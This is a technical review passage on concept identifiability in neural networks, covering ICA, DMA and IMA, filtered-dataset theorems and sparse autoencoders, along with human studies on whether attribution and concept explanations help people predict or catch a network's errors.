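ICA excludes normal distributions because two independent, normally distributed values with equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. PCA and ICA also fail when concepts are correlated, as the wing and head colours of birds often are. Leemann and colleagues designed DMA and IMA for such cases. Both rely on how concepts change an image instead of how often they occur together.

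A two-pixel image shows how IMA and DMA differ. Suppose the pixel gradients of two concepts are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum and difference have the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are also perpendicular, so IMA can't rule them out. DMA can, because both gradients involve both pixels. But if the second concept's gradient is (0, 2) in another image, the sum and difference have the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2) there. The dot product of these gradients is −3, so IMA can reject the sum and difference too. Leemann and colleagues give the example of "left sky" and "right sky". If these always affect the pixels equally strongly, IMA might find "upper sky" and "lower sky" instead.

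On each of two sets of artificial images, the method whose conditions held recovered the concepts perfectly and the other failed. A harder test used autoencoders trained on pictures of geometric shapes with six known properties, some correlated. DMA matched the properties best in 11 of 12 combinations of network and correlated pair. In one of these, it scored 0.641 on a scale where 1 is a perfect one-to-one match, compared with 0.574 for ICA, 0.497 for the network's own units and 0.263 for PCA.

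In a classifier trained on similar pictures, ICA scored much higher than DMA when there were no correlations (0.652 against 0.369), but slightly lower under the strongest correlation (0.409 against 0.435). These scores are far from 1, and Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real images seldom meet the conditions exactly. Because $D$ is square, the theorems also don't cover layers with more concepts than units.

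### Filtering the data by concept

Rajendran and colleagues proved that additional datasets can make concepts identifiable no matter how strongly the concepts are correlated. In their model, each input is $x = f(z)$, where $z$ is a hidden vector with $d_z$ entries. The function $f$ may be highly nonlinear, but it must be differentiable and map different vectors to different inputs. A concept is a linear map on the hidden space, made up of one or more basic concepts. Each basic concept is a vector $a_i$, and its value for an input is $c_i = a_i \cdot z$. For example, the concept "small dark red object" combines size and redness.

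The researcher starts with an unfiltered dataset, in which $z$ has the density $p(z)$. Each further dataset keeps inputs whose values for certain concepts are close to chosen targets, as when someone collects only pictures of dark red objects. The filter measures each value with a normally distributed error of variance $\sigma^2$. If dataset $e$ filters for the concepts in $S_e$ with targets $b_{e,i}$, its density is

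$$p_e(z) \propto p(z) \prod_{i \in S_e} \exp\left(-\frac{(c_i - b_{e,i})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

According to the theorem, the datasets determine the values of $n$ basic concepts for every input, up to order, scale and a constant shift. This typically takes $n + 2$ datasets, including the unfiltered one, however large the hidden space is. For five concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions, seven datasets are enough. Most earlier theorems aimed to recover the whole hidden space, which would take about 1,000 datasets in this example.

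The proof rests on the ratio of the filtered density to the unfiltered one:

$$\ln \frac{p_e(z)}{p(z)} = \sum_{i \in S_e} \left(-\frac{c_i^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{b_{e,i}\,c_i}{\sigma^2}\right) + \text{constant}$$

The unknown density $p(z)$ has cancelled, so correlations between the concepts do not affect the ratio. A classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart can estimate this ratio from data. Any two models that fit the data must therefore give the same ratio for every input.

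With a single concept and $\sigma = 1$, the ratio is $-(c - b)^2/2$ plus a constant. On its own, it shows how far an input is from the target but not on which side. A second filtered dataset resolves this. If the targets are 0 and 2, the two log ratios are

$$r_1 = -\tfrac{1}{2}c^2 + \text{constant}, \qquad r_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}c^2 + 2c + \text{constant},$$

and subtracting them leaves $r_2 - r_1 = 2c$ plus a constant. The squares cancel, and what remains is the concept's value up to scale and shift. With more concepts, the proof combines the datasets in a similar way and uses derivatives to separate one concept from another.

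For this to work, the basic concepts must be linearly independent, and the datasets must be varied enough that, for any two concepts, some dataset is filtered for the first but not the second. The targets must also differ so that the squares can cancel without cancelling the linear terms, which is almost certain if the targets are random. Nobody needs to know which concepts each dataset was filtered for.

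Rajendran and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two to four concepts in hidden spaces of three to eight dimensions. They trained a network to distinguish each filtered dataset from the unfiltered one, and gave its last layer the same form as the formula for the log ratio. The recovered values had an $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.99 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. The mean correlation coefficient, which measures how well individual concepts match, ranged from 0.86 to 0.98.

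These data met the assumptions by design, but real data may not. A concept may occupy a curved region or several clusters, so that no linear map gives its value. People who collect pictures of red objects may also prefer sharp, well-centred ones, and the ratio would then reflect sharpness and centring as well as redness. The theorem also assumes exact densities, which would require unlimited data.

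The theorem shows that filtered datasets contain enough information to recover the concepts, but ordinary networks don't train on labelled sets of this kind. For language models, Rajendran and colleagues assume that varied training text has a similar effect.

### Theorems about classifiers and sparse autoencoders

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) analyzes ordinary classifiers, assuming that hidden variables $z$ determine the probability of each label through $\mathrm{softmax}(W^* z)$. The rank $n'$ of $W^*$ is the number of independent combinations of hidden variables that affect the label. Zhou and Klindt proved that if the last layer before the output has at least $n'$ units, then in every best solution the part of that layer's activations that affects the output is a linear function of $z$. With fewer units, the best solution is generally nonlinear. In tests with $n' = 8$,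 a linear encoder matched the true probabilities almost perfectly when it had eight or more units, but did worse than a nonlinear encoder when both had fewer.

A linear function can still mix the variables, as in the bird example. Zhou and Klindt give one set of conditions under which each unit represents exactly one variable. The number of units must equal the number of variables, and activations and variables cannot be negative. Each variable must follow an exponential distribution within a class, and training must favour small activations while keeping their variance fixed.

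A calculation shows why these conditions discourage mixing. If a variable has a mean and variance of 1, a unit that copies it has an average squared activation of 1 + 1² = 2. A unit that computes $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ from two such variables also has a variance of 1, but its mean is $\sqrt{2}$, so its average squared activation is 1 + 2 = 3, which incurs a larger penalty.

When there are more variables than units, a sparse method can still recover the variables if at most $k$ are active at once and no two such combinations produce the same activations. In simulations, a method that learned the directions itself reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when only one was active per input, and did notably worse when more than one was active.

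The evidence from real networks is indirect. In four vision networks, units that scored higher for interpretability tended to have closer counterparts in the other networks. The pattern was weaker in language models, and it was not statistically significant in recordings from two monkeys. Zhou and Klindt regard the question of whether a true set of sparse variables underlies real data as the largest gap in the theory.

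With sparse autoencoders, the concept values may also be ambiguous even when the directions are fixed. Suppose the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and at most two concepts can be active. The activation (1, 1) could then be either the first two concepts together or the third alone. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that two encoders can share a set of directions and reconstruct activations equally well, yet give different concept values.

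They also proved that separate runs must give nearly the same directions and values if reconstruction is nearly perfect, concepts that may be confused have nearly perpendicular directions, and concepts occur in sufficiently varied combinations. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation (2026)* proves more general results about what a wide enough autoencoder can represent, including concepts that overlap or have irregular shapes. However, these results do not show whether training would find such a solution.

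### Tests with planted concepts

Nelson and colleagues compared four sparse autoencoders on artificial activations with 768 dimensions, built from 4,096 random directions. They trained each design several times and measured how well the runs agreed, then did the same on real activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. In the table, "directions" is the average cosine similarity of matched directions, and "active" is the overlap between the sets of active concepts (1 is perfect for both):

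| Design | Planted: directions | Planted: active | Pythia: directions | Pythia: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| TopK with negative values allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| The same, with a penalty for similar directions | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| The same, with an encoder that works in five steps | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

These scores compare runs with each other, not with the planted concepts. But the last design also reconstructed the artificial activations almost perfectly, so it probably found the planted concepts. The artificial concepts had both positive and negative values, which put ordinary TopK at a disadvantage. Choi and colleagues' ConSDL had done similarly well on artificial concepts.

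On Pythia, the design that did best on artificial data reconstructed the activations best but gave the least consistent results across runs. Results for DINOv2 were similar. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in training, but real activations may also lack the structure that the artificial ones had. Recovering planted concepts is therefore a minimum requirement for a method, but it doesn't show that the method will work on a real network.

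Most of these tests assume that a concept is a direction. *MAxBench (2026)*, a benchmark for concept recovery, also covers methods that represent a concept as a low-dimensional subspace or as a curve through the average activations for each of the concept's values.

### Labels that change the explanation

Labelled examples do not guarantee a unique vector for a concept either. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained two concept activation vectors for each of 32 concepts in a scene classifier, one on ADE20k images and one on Pascal images. Both sets of vectors recognised their concepts reasonably well, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was only 0.078. For "ceiling", one of the closer pairs, it was 0.267.

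The choice of images also changed which concepts seemed to matter. When the researchers predicted the classifier's output from labelled concepts, the explanation for "corn field" included "dog" with Pascal images but not with ADE20k images. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

Ramaswamy and colleagues then asked whether networks could plausibly use the concepts in such explanations. If a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets, toilets should be easier to learn than bathrooms. They trained linear classifiers for the concepts on activations from a ResNet-18 and measured average precision, adjusted for how common each concept or class was. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts, compared with 37.5% for the scenes they are used to explain. For the bird attributes often used in concept bottlenecks, it was 2.3%, compared with 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom"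 scored 43.3%, and one explanation of it relied on toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, which all scored lower.

This comparison favours the classes, because the scene network had trained on them directly, while only a linear classifier on the network's existing activations had learned the concepts. A network might also use a rough version of a concept that does not match people's labels. Still, the size of the gap is a good reason to doubt explanations built from concepts that are hard to learn.

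### Predicting a network's answers

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured an explanation's usefulness by whether it helps people predict a network's answers. They recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for three tasks and tested six kinds of attribution map. Participants studied 15 images with the network's answers, in three rounds of five. After each round, they predicted the network's answers for seven new images without seeing any explanations.

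The first network distinguished huskies from wolves partly by the background. After three rounds, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of its answers, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. A third group saw maps of eye-catching regions unrelated to the network and predicted 61.4% correctly, so the benefit did not come simply from having something extra to look at. On a leaf classification task, the best maps helped less, raising people's prediction accuracy from 78.6% to about 86%. When the network had to distinguish red foxes from kit foxes, no map helped significantly.

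Standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which maps would help. Maps were least useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike, as fox ears do. Colin and colleagues concluded that people may need to know what the network detects in those parts of the image, as well as which parts it uses. This is the usual argument for concept-based explanations, but CRAFT's results on the same three tasks support it only partially. CRAFT's concepts helped people on the husky and wolf task but not on the fox task.

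### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used 19 studies, each with 50 participants, to test whether explanations help people notice a network's mistakes. It covered four methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heat maps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are networks that compare parts of a photograph with learned examples called prototypes.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and picked the correct one, so guessing would give 25%. The researchers hid the class names and used bird species, so that participants had to rely on the explanations:

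| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right answer picked from four, when the network was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every explanation method tested, people accepted more than half of the network's wrong predictions. When the network was wrong, people chose the right answer from four options only 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet. Prototypes can also mislead because people and the network disagree about what looks similar. For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's similarity ratings and the network's was 0.06.

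*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers (2023)* objects that HIVE did not show prototypes as the networks use them. HIVE hid the activation values, sorted the prototypes by class, and asked for detailed ratings of vague qualities, which people give inconsistently. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays after pilot studies, partly because ProtoTree's full explanation overwhelmed participants. The criticism weakens HIVE's comparison between methods more than its finding that people tend to trust explained predictions, because that finding also held for the heat maps.

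Explanations helped people much more in the concept relevance propagation study, but participants only had to judge one known cue, the black border. Choosing between bird species requires weighing many cues at once.

### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues adapted HIVE's design to explanations that add up weighted concepts, such as "bed" and "lamp" for "bedroom". They divided 125 participants into groups that saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or ten example images per class instead. People in the concept groups marked which concepts appeared in a photograph. The software used their marks to calculate a score for each of four classes, and the researchers counted how often the highest score belonged to the network's answer:

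| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Concepts gave participants little or no advantage over example images, which took less time. The difference of about four percentage points is small compared with the standard deviations of participants' scores, which were 22 to 30 points. The study also left out photographs for which the explanation, calculated from the true concept labels, disagreed with the network. Even for the remaining photographs, participants' mistakes in recognising concepts often led to the wrong class.

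When participants could choose between 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, knowing that longer explanations matched the network more often, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32. This limit reflects participants' preferences rather than a drop in the accuracy of their predictions, which was almost the same with 8 and 32 concepts and was not tested with more. Participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers expect that developers looking for errors might accept longer explanations.
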